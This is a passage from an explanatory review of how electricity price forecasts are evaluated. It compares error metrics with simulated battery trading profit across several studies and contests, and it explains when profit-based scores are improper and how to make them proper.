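The first drawback is computing time, since every training step has to solve the battery's scheduling problem for a batch of days. For one linear model and one year of forecasts, Mukherjee and Panda solved between 35,000 and a million such problems, which took between half a minute and seven minutes on a single processor core. Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle for a small battery, but a serious one for a large neural network or a power plant whose schedule takes minutes to optimise.

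The resulting forecasts are also hard to interpret as prices. A battery's profit barely depends on the price level, so the training does little to correct errors in it. In the first year of Mukherjee and Panda's study, one model's forecasts were on average about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour too high, in a market where prices were capped at 12,000 rupees and later 10,000. Longer training reduced this bias to about 430 rupees. They address the problem by taking the daily average from an ordinary regression and using the decision-focused model only for how prices vary within the day. Adding squared error to the loss also helps. In Sang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on SPO+ alone earned almost the same as one trained on the combined loss but had twice the RMSE.

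A model trained for one decision may be useless for another. A retailer who read those Indian forecasts as prices would have hedged far too much. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski point out that in many firms the generation, trading and risk departments use the same forecasts but face different costs, and that many firms buy their forecasts from outside and can't retrain the model. Such firms can still use regret to choose among the forecasts on offer, with a separate simulation for each department. But when profit is used to choose, it often separates good forecasts poorly, and forecasters can game it.

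## How closely accuracy tracks profit

Accuracy tracks profit closely when the forecasts differ widely in accuracy and errors directly affect the user's income. Among forecasts of similar quality, it is a poor guide to profit. Researchers have measured the correlation in battery simulations, a live energy-trading contest and a year-long investment contest, with results ranging from about zero to about 0.9. The relationship matters because simulating a user's decisions takes more work than averaging errors, and an evaluator could skip the simulation if the more accurate forecast nearly always earned more.

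### Forecasts of similar quality

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski tested 192 forecasts of German hourly prices from 2020 to 2024. They used three types of model: a linear regression, a small neural network and LEAR, one of the two benchmark models of Lago and colleagues. They built eight versions of each type by varying whether it transformed the prices, whether it predicted the price itself or its distance from the day's average, and whether it used one set of coefficients for all hours or a separate set for each hour. For each version, they made seven forecasts using training windows of 56 to 1,460 days, then averaged the seven to make an eighth.

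Two simulated batteries, each storing 3 MWh, then traded on every forecast once a day. One can fill up in an hour and the other needs three. For every stretch of 365 days, Maciejowska and colleagues ranked the forecasts by profit and by several measures of quality, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. These are the averages over all the stretches:

| Measure of forecast quality | Correlation with profit, one-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
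|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Min-max hour deviation | −0.76 | −0.84 |
| Joint spread of the 24 hourly errors | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Daily rank correlation of forecast and actual prices | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Min-max price deviation | **−0.96** | **−0.90** |

If a lower error always went with a higher profit, the correlation between MAE and profit would be −1. It was −0.17, so MAE gives almost no indication of which forecast will earn more. Among the 64 LEAR forecasts alone, the correlation between MAE and the one-hour battery's profit was −0.002. The link between MAE and profit also weakened over time, from about −0.45 at the start to between −0.24 and 0.12 in the last two years.

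The choice of forecast still mattered, but MAE was a poor guide to which forecasts earned more. In 2024 the best of the 192 earned the one-hour battery €102.57 per megawatt-hour and the worst €83.38, while perfect foresight would have earned €109.05. In conference slides on the same study, Maciejowska and colleagues add that neural networks were the most accurate of the three model types and linear regressions the least, yet the best profits from each type were almost the same. For the linear regressions and LEAR, fitting all hours together increased the error but gave the highest profits. This may be because separate models for each hour make separate errors, which can rank two hours' prices in the wrong order.

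Serafin and Nitka found a similar mismatch when they compared seven ways of choosing training data for the same regression. The most accurate method estimates the regression on past days that resemble the day being forecast, and averages the forecasts from samples of several sizes. It had the lowest RMSE in 11 of 12 combinations of market and year, but it never had the highest battery profit.

That sounds damning, but the yearly figures hide a pattern. Pooling the four German years gives this:

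| Training data | RMSE, 2021–24 (€/MWh) | Battery profit | Share of perfect-foresight profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar days, several sample sizes averaged | **31.5** | €57,918 | 78.2% |
| 182 most similar days | 32.1 | **€58,282** | **78.6%** |
| Average of six windows | 32.7 | €58,058 | 78.3% |
| 364 most similar days | 33.6 | €58,167 | 78.5% |
| Average of all 673 windows | 33.9 | €57,284 | 77.3% |
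| All days, similar ones weighted more | 34.0 | €57,333 | 77.4% |
| One window of 728 days | 37.3 | €55,331 | 74.7% |

The rank correlation between low RMSE and high profit is 0.71. The least accurate method earned the least in each of the four years. The four most accurate methods earned within 1% of one another, so their profit ranking means little. When Serafin and Nitka compare improvements year by year, they find no correlation in the German data and a weak one in the data for Spain and New England.

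### Measures closer to the trade

The min-max price deviation has by far the strongest correlation with profit in the first table, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. Take the hours that the forecast marks as the day's cheapest and dearest. The deviation adds up how far the actual prices in those two hours are from the day's actual lowest and highest prices:

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(P_t^{\text{at forecast min}} - P_t^{\min}\big) + \big(P_t^{\max} - P_t^{\text{at forecast max}}\big)\Big]$$

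Suppose the hour forecast to be cheapest has an actual price of €25 when the day's lowest price was €20, and the hour forecast to be most expensive has an actual price of €90 when the highest was €100. The deviation is 5 + 10 = €15. The one-hour battery loses 2% when charging and 3% when discharging, so its regret is 5/0.98 + 0.97 × 10 = €14.80. Operating costs cancel out because this battery trades every day. Perfect-foresight profit is the same for every forecast, so ranking forecasts by regret gives the same order as ranking them by profit.

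The correlation of −0.96 is therefore close to a correlation of profit with itself. Calculating the deviation already amounts to running a simple version of the simulation, so the result doesn't show that a statistical measure can replace the simulation. The deviation doesn't match profit exactly because it ignores the order of the two hours, while the battery has to charge before it discharges. The correlation is weaker for the three-hour battery, which buys and sells in blocks.

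The daily rank correlation is a better candidate for a general measure, because it uses all 24 hours and assumes nothing about the battery. Its link with profit was stable until the second half of 2023, then weakened. The link stayed above 0.62 for the three-hour battery, but by the end of 2024 it had fallen to 0.26 for the one-hour battery, which made the measure a poor stand-in for profit there.

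Maciejowska and colleagues do not explain this fall, but extreme prices are one possible cause. Selling in the hour when the price peaked at €936.28, rather than in an hour when it was €500, would add more than a euro per megawatt-hour to the year's average daily profit. By comparison, the standard deviation of profit among the 192 forecasts was €3.81. The same day has a weight of 1/366 in the average rank correlation.

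The min-max hour deviation measures how many hours separate the forecast's cheapest and most expensive hours from the actual ones. Its absolute correlation with the one-hour battery's profit fell from about 0.75 to 0.1 within a year because solar power has given many days two cheap periods, one at night and one around midday. A forecast that picks the wrong one may be ten hours off and still lose almost no profit.

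### Whether only the order of prices matters

Falezza makes a stronger claim for rank correlation. If only the order of prices matters, a forecast with a high enough Kendall correlation is good enough for intraday trading, whatever its MAE. The evidence comes from a simulated battery of 10 MW and 10 MWh that revises its German intraday trades every 15 minutes. Five forecasts took turns as the input for 2023 to 2025:

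| Forecast | MAE (€/MWh) | Kendall correlation | Share of perfect-foresight revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 0 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Decision-tree model for 8 hours, then day-ahead prices | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Day-ahead prices | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Decision-tree model throughout | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Yesterday's intraday prices | 30.1 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

Ranking the five by MAE gives the same order as ranking them by revenue, as Falezza acknowledges, so the table can't show that rank correlation is a better guide to revenue than MAE. It does show diminishing returns from greater accuracy. Replacing yesterday's prices with any of the models triples revenue, but cutting the model's MAE from €2.75 to €1.30 adds half a percentage point, which Falezza puts at less than €9 a day for a battery that earns about €1,750.

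The threshold comes from a separate experiment with 24,000 simulations. Falezza mixed actual prices with random noise, adjusting the share of noise until the artificial forecast had a chosen Kendall correlation. Captured revenue rose steeply up to a correlation of 0.70 and then levelled off. Above a threshold somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, it was at least 97% of the maximum. The threshold was the same in crisis years as in normal ones.

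More noise lowers the rank correlation and raises the MAE at the same time, so this design cannot separate their effects. Falezza would have needed forecasts with the same MAE but different rankings, or the same rankings but different MAEs.

A robustness check in the same paper also suggests that the size of price differences matters, as well as the order of prices. Mixing in noise shrinks the differences between the forecast prices. When Falezza instead generated forecasts that kept the full range of actual prices, the threshold rose to between 0.95 and 0.99, so no single threshold applies to all forecasts. Falezza thinks a battery planning with shrunken differences trades more cautiously, and so loses less when the order is wrong. This effect of size on trading fits the example in the previous section, where a perfectly ordered forecast led to the wrong trade.

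Some of the figures look too extreme for real trading. A rank correlation of exactly zero for yesterday's prices is surprising, because demand and solar output follow a similar pattern each day. The MAE of €2.22 for the day-ahead price is surprisingly low. In *The value of forecasts*, Kath and Ziel (2018) measured how well earlier prices predict German quarter-hourly intraday prices in the calmer market after October 2016. Using the price from an early Austrian auction as the forecast gave an MAE of €8.64, and their best model had an MAE of €7.53. Falezza's intraday prices may follow the day-ahead auction more closely than actual trades do, which would make the 99% figures too high.

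### A live contest in which accuracy paid

The clearest case of accuracy increasing profit comes from forecasts of volume, not price. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month contest, HEFTcom, in which teams forecast and sold the output of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and the solar farms of eastern England, about 3.6 GW in all. By 9:20am UTC each day, every team submitted nine quantiles of the next day's output for each half-hour, from the 10% to the 90% level, and the quantity it wanted to sell in the British day-ahead auction. Because the forecasts were live, information about the outcomes could not leak into them.

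The forecasting track used the average pinball loss over the nine quantiles. The trading track used revenue. If a team sold $x$ megawatt-hours at the day-ahead price $\pi_D$ and the farms produced $y$, its revenue for the half-hour was

$$R = x\,\pi_D + (y-x)\big(\pi_S - 0.07\,(y-x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the imbalance price, at which the grid operator settles any difference between sales and output. Under such a single price, as an earlier section explained, the best offer is all or nothing and the output forecast is worthless. The 0.07 changes that. It represents the effect of the team's own surplus or shortfall on the imbalance price, which moves against the team by 7p for every megawatt-hour. The best offer in hindsight is then

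$$x^* = y - \frac{\pi_S - \pi_D}{0.14}$$

and any other offer loses $0.07\,(x-x^*)^2$ compared with it. If the two prices are equal, selling 100 megawatt-hours too many costs £700 and selling 200 too many costs £2,800. Errors in the output forecast therefore go straight into the revenue, and they do so as squares.

*A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (Pu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), by the team that came third in trading, gives a formula for the combined loss from errors in the output forecast and in the forecast gap between the two prices. By this formula, misjudging the gap by £10 costs £357, as much as misjudging the output by 71 megawatt-hours. The team also trained a separate output model on squared error for its bids, because pinball loss was the wrong target for trading.

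On 19 January 2024, a fault in Hornsea 1's export cable limited how much the wind farm could deliver. Market rules require public notice of such outages, but neither the organisers nor the teams were monitoring these notices. The contest began on 1 February, and the organisers restarted it on 20 February after they noticed the fault. Technical problems also delayed the weather data. The winning team had a separate model for each weather service, so when one service's data was missing it could use the other models' predictions. On 23 March, Hornsea 1 stopped for seven hours because wholesale prices were negative, and no team had predicted the stoppage.

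Of the 24 teams that finished, SVK won both tracks, with a pinball loss of 22.18 MWh and revenue of £88.88 million. The organisers' benchmark, which took no account of the cable fault, had a loss of 53.58 MWh and earned £82.23 million. The rank correlation between the two tracks, calculated from the teams' final ranks, is 0.91. Browell and colleagues fitted a line to the teams with a pinball loss below 31 MWh, excluding outliers. Each extra megawatt-hour of loss was associated with £0.18 million less revenue (95% confidence interval £0.11 million to £0.25 million).

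A change of roughly 4% in a leading team's pinball loss corresponds to about 0.2% of its revenue. Most of the revenue comes from selling the output at the market price, so a better forecast can increase it only slightly.

Bidding skill mattered about as much. Teams that bid strategically offered more or less than their median forecast, depending on which way they expected the price gap to go. Three teams gained more than £0.5 million each this way, which the organisers equate with a forecast improvement of over 10%. One of them, Ihubex, came twelfth in forecasting and seventh in trading. A team that forecast its output perfectly and offered that quantity would have earned £92.0 million, only about £3 million more than SVK. With perfect knowledge of the prices as well, it would have earned £105.2 million. Most of the money the teams missed therefore depended on the price gap, which the forecasting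 track did not score.

Rnt, the second-placed team, mostly offered its median forecast without any strategy. It used its own AI weather models instead of the usual sources, and its advantage may have come from making different mistakes from everyone else. When most British wind forecasts are too high, the system runs short and the imbalance price rises, so a team that shares the error has to buy its shortfall at a high price. Two forecasts with the same pinball loss can lead to different profits if one tends to be wrong when the market is right.

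### Forecasts that investors did not follow

In financial markets, forecast accuracy can be completely unrelated to profit. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that ran from March 2022 to early 2023. Every four weeks, teams could submit forecasts and a portfolio for 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. The forecasts gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100. The forecasting score compared the cumulative probabilities with the outcome, much as the CRPS does. The investment score divided a portfolio's total return by the standard deviation of its daily returns.

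Across the 138 teams that submitted original forecasts, the correlation between forecasting score and investment score was 0.04. It was 0.7 among the top 20% of teams in the combined ranking, but the organisers selected those teams using the same two scores. Among the top 5%, it was 0.12. When the organisers selected the best teams by forecasting score alone, or by investment score alone, the correlation was around zero or negative.

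Only 38 of 163 teams beat a benchmark that gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, so few had any forecasting skill to profit from. Eleven teams beat both the forecasting and investment benchmarks, and none of them improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%.

Many portfolios also had little to do with the forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues found no sign that the 15 best investors put more money into the assets they forecast more accurately. The same was true of the best investors among the teams whose portfolios did follow their predicted rankings. Effort also varied, with only 26 teams making a new submission in all 12 rounds and 39 submitting only once, at the start.

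Doubts about the link between accuracy and profit predate both contests. Serafin and Nitka cite a 2012 study of stock-return models by Cenesizoglu and Timmermann as early support for the view that error metrics and economic measures often give conflicting results. Electricity researchers took up the question later, and in 2018 Kath and Ziel complained that most price-forecasting studies measured only accuracy. They tested whether they could use their forecasts to predict which of two German quarter-hourly markets would have the higher price, and concluded that even simple strategies could be profitable if the forecasts were decent.

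### Why the correlations differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how different the forecasts were to begin with. Suppose a forecast's profit is $b$ times its accuracy plus other influences that have nothing to do with accuracy. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of accuracy among the forecasts in the study, and $u$ the standard deviation of the other influences. The correlation between accuracy and profit is then

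$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2s^2+u^2}}$$

If differences in accuracy move profit twice as much as other influences do, the correlation $r$ between accuracy and profit is 0.89. If the researcher keeps only forecasts of similar accuracy, so that these differences move profit a quarter as much as the other influences do, $r$ drops to 0.24. An extra unit of accuracy still adds the same profit in both cases.

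In HEFTcom, the rank correlation between forecasting and trading performance is 0.91 across all 24 teams, but −0.02 among the eight teams ranked sixth to thirteenth in forecasting, whose pinball losses lie between 25.74 and 30.04 MWh. Leaving out one of these eight, which came sixth in forecasting and thirteenth in trading, raises the correlation among the rest to 0.46. With so few similar competitors, one bad trading strategy can hide the relationship between accuracy and profit.

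The 192 German forecasts resemble that middle group more than the full field. None of them is a naive forecast, and in 2024 the average one captured 87% of the perfect-foresight profit. Many come from the same model fitted to slightly different windows, so they provide much less evidence than 192 independent models would. Falezza's five forecasts, by contrast, differ so widely in accuracy, with MAEs from zero to €30, that almost any sensible measure would rank them correctly.

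Studies also differ in how much of the forecast the decision uses. In HEFTcom, the error in every half-hour affected the settlement. A one-hour battery uses only two hours out of 24, so most of the errors included in MAE don't affect its profit. The three-hour battery uses six hours, and the correlation between its profit and MAE was about twice as strong (−0.37 compared with −0.17).

Some income does not depend on the forecast. Falezza's battery also traded in reserve markets, with 5 of its 10 MW committed to frequency containment reserve in all 157 test weeks. With a simple bidding rule, it earned €1,696 a day from all markets, of which €1,131 came from reserves. A better intraday forecast can improve only the remaining third of such a battery's income.

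Noise in profits weakens all these correlations. In M6, the investment score of a portfolio with no skill, whose daily returns averaged zero, would still have varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 15.5, the square root of the contest's 240 trading days. The actual scores of 148 teams had a standard deviation of 9.8. Luck alone could have produced differences of that size, even though teams traded the same 100 assets in the same year and so shared some of their luck. Because the investment scores reflected so little skill, even excellent forecasting scores would have shown little correlation with them.

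Battery simulations can be just as noisy when costs are high. In Serafin and Nitka's results for New England in 2023, averaging forecasts from 673 calibration windows gave an RMSE 5% lower than using the single 728-day window, yet the battery made half as much, $148 against $295. Judging by the profits per trade, those totals came from about 25 and 18 trades respectively, so two or three lucky days could reverse the result.

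An evaluator can check how far to trust an error metric by running the profit simulation once, over several years, on a wide range of forecasts, from a naive one to the best available. If profit rises steadily as the error falls, the metric is good enough to weed out poor forecasts. To choose among the best few, the evaluator still needs the simulation, with enough trades to tell them apart.

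## Where profit fails as a score

A battery simulation can distinguish between forecasts with similar errors, but it is fair only if forecasters can't earn more by reporting probabilities they don't believe. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, Hirsch and Ziel show that a popular trading rule, used in seven of the studies they survey, fails this condition. They also prove that a battery test can meet the condition and still give a poor forecast a perfect score.

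### Earning more by overstating uncertainty

The rule comes from Uniejewski (2023), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*. A battery trades one megawatt-hour at a time and normally starts the day half full, so that it can charge or discharge first. Each day the trader does the following:

1. Use the median forecast to pick the best hour to buy and the best hour to sell.
2. Choose a prediction interval, such as the 80% interval, which runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.
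3. Offer to buy in the cheap hour at any price up to its 90% quantile, and to sell in the expensive hour at any price down to its 10% quantile.
4. If only one order goes through, add an order without a price limit the next day to bring the battery back to half full.

The trader pays or receives the auction price, not the limit, so a generous limit costs nothing on an ordinary day. In Uniejewski's study of the Iberian market, trading with limits set from 94% intervals earned up to 3.5% more per megawatt-hour than trading without limits.

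Hirsch and Ziel simplify the last step by assuming that both orders go through or neither does. The expected profit is then a product:

$$E[\text{profit}] = P(\text{both orders go through}) \times E[\text{profit} \mid \text{both orders go through}]$$

A forecaster who overstates uncertainty reports quantiles that are further apart, which widens the limits. More trades go through, but the extra ones are less profitable on average. Whether this raises total profit depends on how large the price spread usually is.

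Two settings from their simulation show both outcomes. In the first, the cheap hour costs €50 on average and the expensive one €100, each with a standard deviation of €10. In the second, the averages are €90 and €100 and the standard deviation is €20. Prices are normally distributed and independent, and the trader uses 80% intervals. Without battery losses, the expected profits in euros are:

| Standard deviation the forecaster reports | Days with a trade | Wide spread, per trade | Wide spread, per day | Narrow spread, per trade | Narrow spread, per day |
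|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true one | 55% | **58.79** | 32.12 | **27.58** | **15.07** |
| The true one | 81% | 53.90 | 43.66 | 17.80 | 14.42 |
| Twice the true one | 99% | 50.30 | **49.78** | 10.60 | 10.49 |

With the wide spread, the honest forecaster comes second on both profit per day and profit per trade. Doubling the standard deviation raises profit per day by 14%, because the trades that the honest limits exclude would have earned €33 on average. Halving it raises profit per trade, because only the best trades go through. With the narrow spread, the overconfident forecaster comes first on both measures.

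In this example, widening the forecast has the same effect as choosing a wider interval. An evaluator can therefore remove the advantage by tuning the interval separately for each model on earlier data, whereas the advantage remains if all models are compared at the same interval level.

The rule also ignores how prices in different hours move together. Suppose the two prices always rise and fall by the same amount, so that the spread is exactly €50 every day. With 80% intervals, the buying order fails on the 10% of days when both prices are unusually high, and the selling order fails on the 10% when both are unusually low, so the trader misses a guaranteed €50 on one day in five.

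*Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) may have the same problem. Its trader switches each day to whichever of nine models scored best on a chosen metric over the previous 30 days. In Germany, profit per megawatt-hour was highest when the metric was the share of days on which both orders would have gone through. That metric beat pinball loss at almost every interval level. But a forecaster with extremely wide intervals would score perfectly on it, so the higher profit is weak evidence that the metric identifies good forecasts.

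Wider intervals can also improve a forecast, because intervals for electricity prices are usually too narrow. In Germany, Uniejewski's best method raised the share of prices inside its 90% intervals to 88.1%, from 86.2% for the unsmoothed version. Its average pinball loss hardly changed, at 5.782 against 5.785. An evaluator can't tell from a gain in profit alone whether the probabilities improved or the limits merely moved further apart. According to the review by Maciejowska and colleagues, the method in earlier work had the best statistical scores in four markets but earned more in only two of them.

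### Making the score honest

A forecaster can game the quantile rule because the rule doesn't choose the best action under the forecast. In the market with the wide spread, the rule excludes trades that are profitable on average under the honest forecaster's own probabilities.

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, explain the general remedy. Write $z(F)$ for the schedule with the highest expected profit under a predictive distribution $F$, and $\Pi(Y, z)$ for the profit of schedule $z$ at prices $Y$. If the forecaster believes $P$ but reports $F$, the profit she expects is

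$$E_P[\Pi(Y, z(F))] \le E_P[\Pi(Y, z(P))]$$

The inequality holds because $z(P)$ is by definition the best schedule under $P$. The forecaster can't expect to gain by misreporting, so profit is then a proper scoring rule. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that the same construction can turn almost any improper score into a proper one.

To apply it to the quantile strategy, the evaluator works out the limits that maximise expected profit under each forecast. For the wide spread, the honest forecaster's best limits are about €100 for buying and €50 for selling, so practically every trade goes through and she expects €50.00 a day. For the narrow spread, they are about €107 and €83, and she expects €15.36 a day. Both expected profits are higher than any daily profit in the table.

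### A perfect score for a poor forecast

Under a proper score, no forecast beats the true distribution on average, but other forecasts may tie with it. Hirsch and Ziel prove that such ties occur when the score is battery profit, so battery profit is not strictly proper. A risk-neutral owner's one-hour battery trades only in the hours forecast to be cheapest and most expensive, so the forecasts for all the other hours can take any values between those two prices without changing the profit.

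Suppose the true mean prices in eight hours are those in the first row, and two forecasters predict them:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean (€/MWh) | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 90 | |
| Forecast C | 20 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 30 | 25 | 100 | 35 | 33.75 |
| Forecast D | 25 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | **3.75** |

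A battery that holds 4 MWh makes at most one full cycle a day without losses. If it can charge fully in one hour, the owner needs one hour to buy and one to sell. If charging takes two or four hours, the owner needs that many of each. These are the expected profits:

| Time to charge fully | Best possible (€) | Forecast C (€) | Forecast D (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 320 | **320** | 260 |
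| Two hours | 290 | 50 | **290** |
| Four hours | 230 | 45 | **230** |

Forecast C's error is nine times as large as D's, but C earns the maximum profit for the one-hour battery because it is right about hours 1 and 7. An owner of the two-hour battery who follows C buys in hours 1 and 6 and sells in hours 2 and 7, which earns 17% of the possible profit. Forecast D mixes up two pairs of neighbouring hours, which reduces the one-hour battery's profit by €60 and doesn't affect the others.

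Forecasts of risk can be wrong without affecting the score as well. If $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the buying and selling prices and $\rho$ is their correlation, the variance of the spread is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_b\,\sigma_s$$

Two prices, each with a standard deviation of €20, and a correlation of 0.5 give a spread with a standard deviation of €20. So do two uncorrelated prices, each with a standard deviation of €14.14. A battery owner trading the spread would see the same risk in both forecasts. But if the first forecast is right, a retailer who has to buy in only one of those hours would badly underestimate the risk by using the second.

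### What happened on German prices

Hirsch and Ziel tested seven probabilistic forecasts on 1,831 days of German prices, from late December 2018 to the end of 2023. The simplest, climatology, draws random prices from the past. The naive forecast starts from last week's prices and adds past errors. Two models build on LEAR, one adding past errors and the other normally distributed ones. The remaining three are versions of a regression that predicts a heavy-tailed distribution for each hour, and they differ only in how they link the hours.

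The simulated battery holds 10 MWh and takes one, two or four hours to charge. Its owner maximises either expected profit or, more cautiously, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average profit over the worst half, quarter or tenth of the forecast scenarios. As a check on the most cautious strategy, the last column of the table gives the share of days on which a four-hour battery earned less than the 10th percentile of its forecast profit.

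| Forecast | MAE (€/MWh) | CRPS | Profit below the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 69.77 | 56.32 | 7% |
| Naive, with past errors | 34.49 | 29.24 | 41% |
| LEAR, with past errors | 16.22 | 13.53 | 32% |
| LEAR, with normal errors | 16.34 | 13.22 | 22% |
| Heavy-tailed regression, hours independent | **14.74** | **10.77** | 25% |
| Heavy-tailed regression, hours linked | **14.74** | **10.77** | 17% |

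The risk-neutral owner earned the most with the heavy-tailed regressions, which agrees with the statistical scores. The quantile rule gave a similar ranking by total profit, but by profit per megawatt-hour the LEAR models ranked first with narrow intervals and the heavy-tailed regressions ranked first with wide ones.

For the owner who cared about the worst tenth or quarter of outcomes, LEAR with past errors earned the most. But profit fell below the model's predicted 10% level on 32% of days, so the model badly understated the risk. It probably earned more because the owner made trades that an accurate estimate of the risk would have discouraged. A model can therefore score higher on total profit by leading a cautious owner to take more risk, and Hirsch and Ziel conclude that total profit is unsuitable for comparing models when the user is averse to risk.

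Counting how often profits fall below the stated level is a useful check, but it can't rank the models either. Climatology comes closest to 10%, although it uses no information specific to tomorrow. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, describe the same problem in bank supervision. A traditional test checks whether a bank's risk estimates are correct given the information behind them, so a simplistic model can pass even when a better-informed one is available. They recommend comparing the bank's model with a standard one, and suggest reversing the burden of proof so that the bank must show that its model is significantly better.

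### Why CVaR needs a partner

An evaluator comparing models for a cautious owner would like to score their CVaR forecasts directly, as squared error scores forecasts of the mean. No metric can do that, because CVaR is not elicitable. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, trace the reason to a result by Gneiting. If the same forecast is best for two different distributions, it must also be best for a mixture of them, because the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the two expected scores.

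CVaR breaks this condition. Take the average of the worst half of outcomes:

- A profit that is always €0 has a CVaR of €0.
- A profit of −€10 with probability 25%, €10 with probability 25% and €20 with probability 50% also has a CVaR of €0, because the worst half consists of −€10 and €10 in equal parts.
- If a coin toss decides which of the two the owner gets, the worst half consists of all the −€10 outcomes and three quarters of the zeros. Its average is −€2.50.

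Any metric that made €0 the best report in the first two cases would also make €0 the best report in the third, where €0 is wrong.

Fissler and colleagues solve the problem by scoring two numbers together. One is the profit quantile $v$ at tail level $a$ (value-at-risk), and the other is the average profit $e$ below it (CVaR). For an actual profit $x$, one version of the score is

$$S(v,e,x) = (\mathbb{1}\{x \le v\} - a)(v - x) + G(e)\left[\tfrac{1}{a}\mathbb{1}\{x \le v\}(v-x) + e - v\right] - \mathcal{G}(e)$$

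Here $G$ is an increasing function and $\mathcal{G}$ is the function whose slope is $G$. The first term is the pinball loss for the quantile. The remaining terms depend on $e$ and can't be split into one part for $v$ and one for $e$.

Applying this to a battery is harder because each model chooses its own trades, so the models' forecasts of $v$ and $e$ describe different quantities. Hirsch and Ziel therefore fix one model's trades, have every model forecast the profit of those trades, and score the forecasts. They repeat this for each model. If another model forecasts the profit of a model's trades significantly better than the model itself does, the battery's owner has reason to distrust that model's decisions. The heavy-tailed regressions scored best on every model's trades. The comparison covers only the hours in which the chosen model trades, so it doesn't show whether the model missed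 better trades.

They also found that the joint score and the pinball loss for the quantile gave similar results, which they take as a sign of robustness. The similarity may be partly due to the units, because their function $G(e) = 1/(1+\exp(-e))$ is almost flat once $e$ is more than about 5 away from zero. If profits are in euros, the joint score then hardly depends on the CVaR forecast and ranks models much as pinball loss does. Dividing profits by their typical size before scoring avoids this.

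### Costs, turbulent years and large batteries

Profit rankings also change with the assumed costs. In Weron and Maciejowska's Spanish results, the point forecast that lets the battery stay idle earned more than seven methods of forecasting the whole distribution when there were no operating costs. With a cost of €40 per trade, it ranked seventh of the eight. Part of that drop may reflect the fact that the other seven methods' risk thresholds were chosen with hindsight. The best threshold also depends on the cost. For the method that earned the most at €40, the most profitable rule without costs was to trade unless the probability of a loss reached 60%. With the cost, that limit fell to 40%.

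Profit also depends on how many trades the simulation allows. For the cautious owner, Hirsch and Ziel compared one purchase and one sale a day with up to 24 orders. More orders let the owner spread the risk over several hours, which raised profits, especially for climatology and for the regression that treats the hours as independent. A simulation with only one purchase and one sale a day therefore makes these two models look worse than they are and exaggerates the benefit of modelling the dependence between hours.

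Total profit over several years mostly reflects the years with large spreads. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski, 2023) splits its German test into a calm period up to 2020, the turbulent years 2021 and 2022, and the calmer year 2023. Two methods earned the most per megawatt-hour in the turbulent years but less than all the others in the calm ones. Within a year, a few days can reverse a ranking by profit, just as one extreme hour can reverse a ranking by MSE.

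All these simulations also assume that the battery's orders don't move the price. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski consider that reasonable for trades of 1 MW, but not for larger volumes. Suppose every megawatt bought raises the price by 5 cents and every megawatt sold lowers it by 5 cents. With a spread of €50, a 10 MW battery earns €490 from one hour of charging instead of the €500 that the simulation reports. Trading 500 MW would eliminate the spread and earn nothing, while the simulation would report €25,000. The owner would earn the most, €6,250, by trading 250 MW.

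Narajewski and Ziel (2021), in *Optimal bidding in hourly and quarter-hourly electricity price auctions*, studied how producers and other participants should split their volumes between two markets. For large volumes, limiting the effect on the price was by far the most important part of the gain, and the gain from exploiting price differences between the markets was marginal. A large battery also has to spread its trades over more hours, so its owner needs a good forecast of the whole day. A test with a small one-hour battery gives little information about which forecast is good over the whole day.

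### Choosing by profit, by accuracy or by both

Realised profit is still relevant. Hirsch and Ziel describe two extreme positions. On the first, only the decision matters, so the ranking by profit is the only relevant one. The owner could even drop the separate forecast and train a single model to make the decision. This position is strongest when the use of the forecast is fixed and known. The owner of one small one-hour battery has no reason to pay for accuracy in hours the battery never uses, and forecast C is the better one for that owner.

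The second position is that a forecaster should aim for the best general-purpose forecast under a strictly proper score. Such a forecast will probably serve many different decisions well and remain useful when the user's assets change. A company that sells forecasts to battery owners, retailers and factories needs this kind of forecast, and so does a battery owner who plans to add storage capacity next year. The forecast isn't guaranteed to give a better result for every decision, though.

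Ehm and colleagues showed that squared error, like a profit test, measures regret from decisions. It adds up a buyer's regret over every possible fixed-price offer, while a profit test counts the regret from one decision. An evaluator can choose a measure in between by adding up the regret from the decisions that users might plausibly face.

Hirsch and Ziel suggest weighting statistical scores and profit together, and having more confidence when the rankings agree. A single weighted number hides disagreements between the rankings, and its weights are arbitrary. Hirsch and Ziel also recommend reporting three layers, which keeps disagreements visible: proper scores, diagnostics tied to the decision, and economic results.

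### A reporting protocol

For point forecasts, those layers can fit into one table. Before looking at any results, the evaluator should settle the following:

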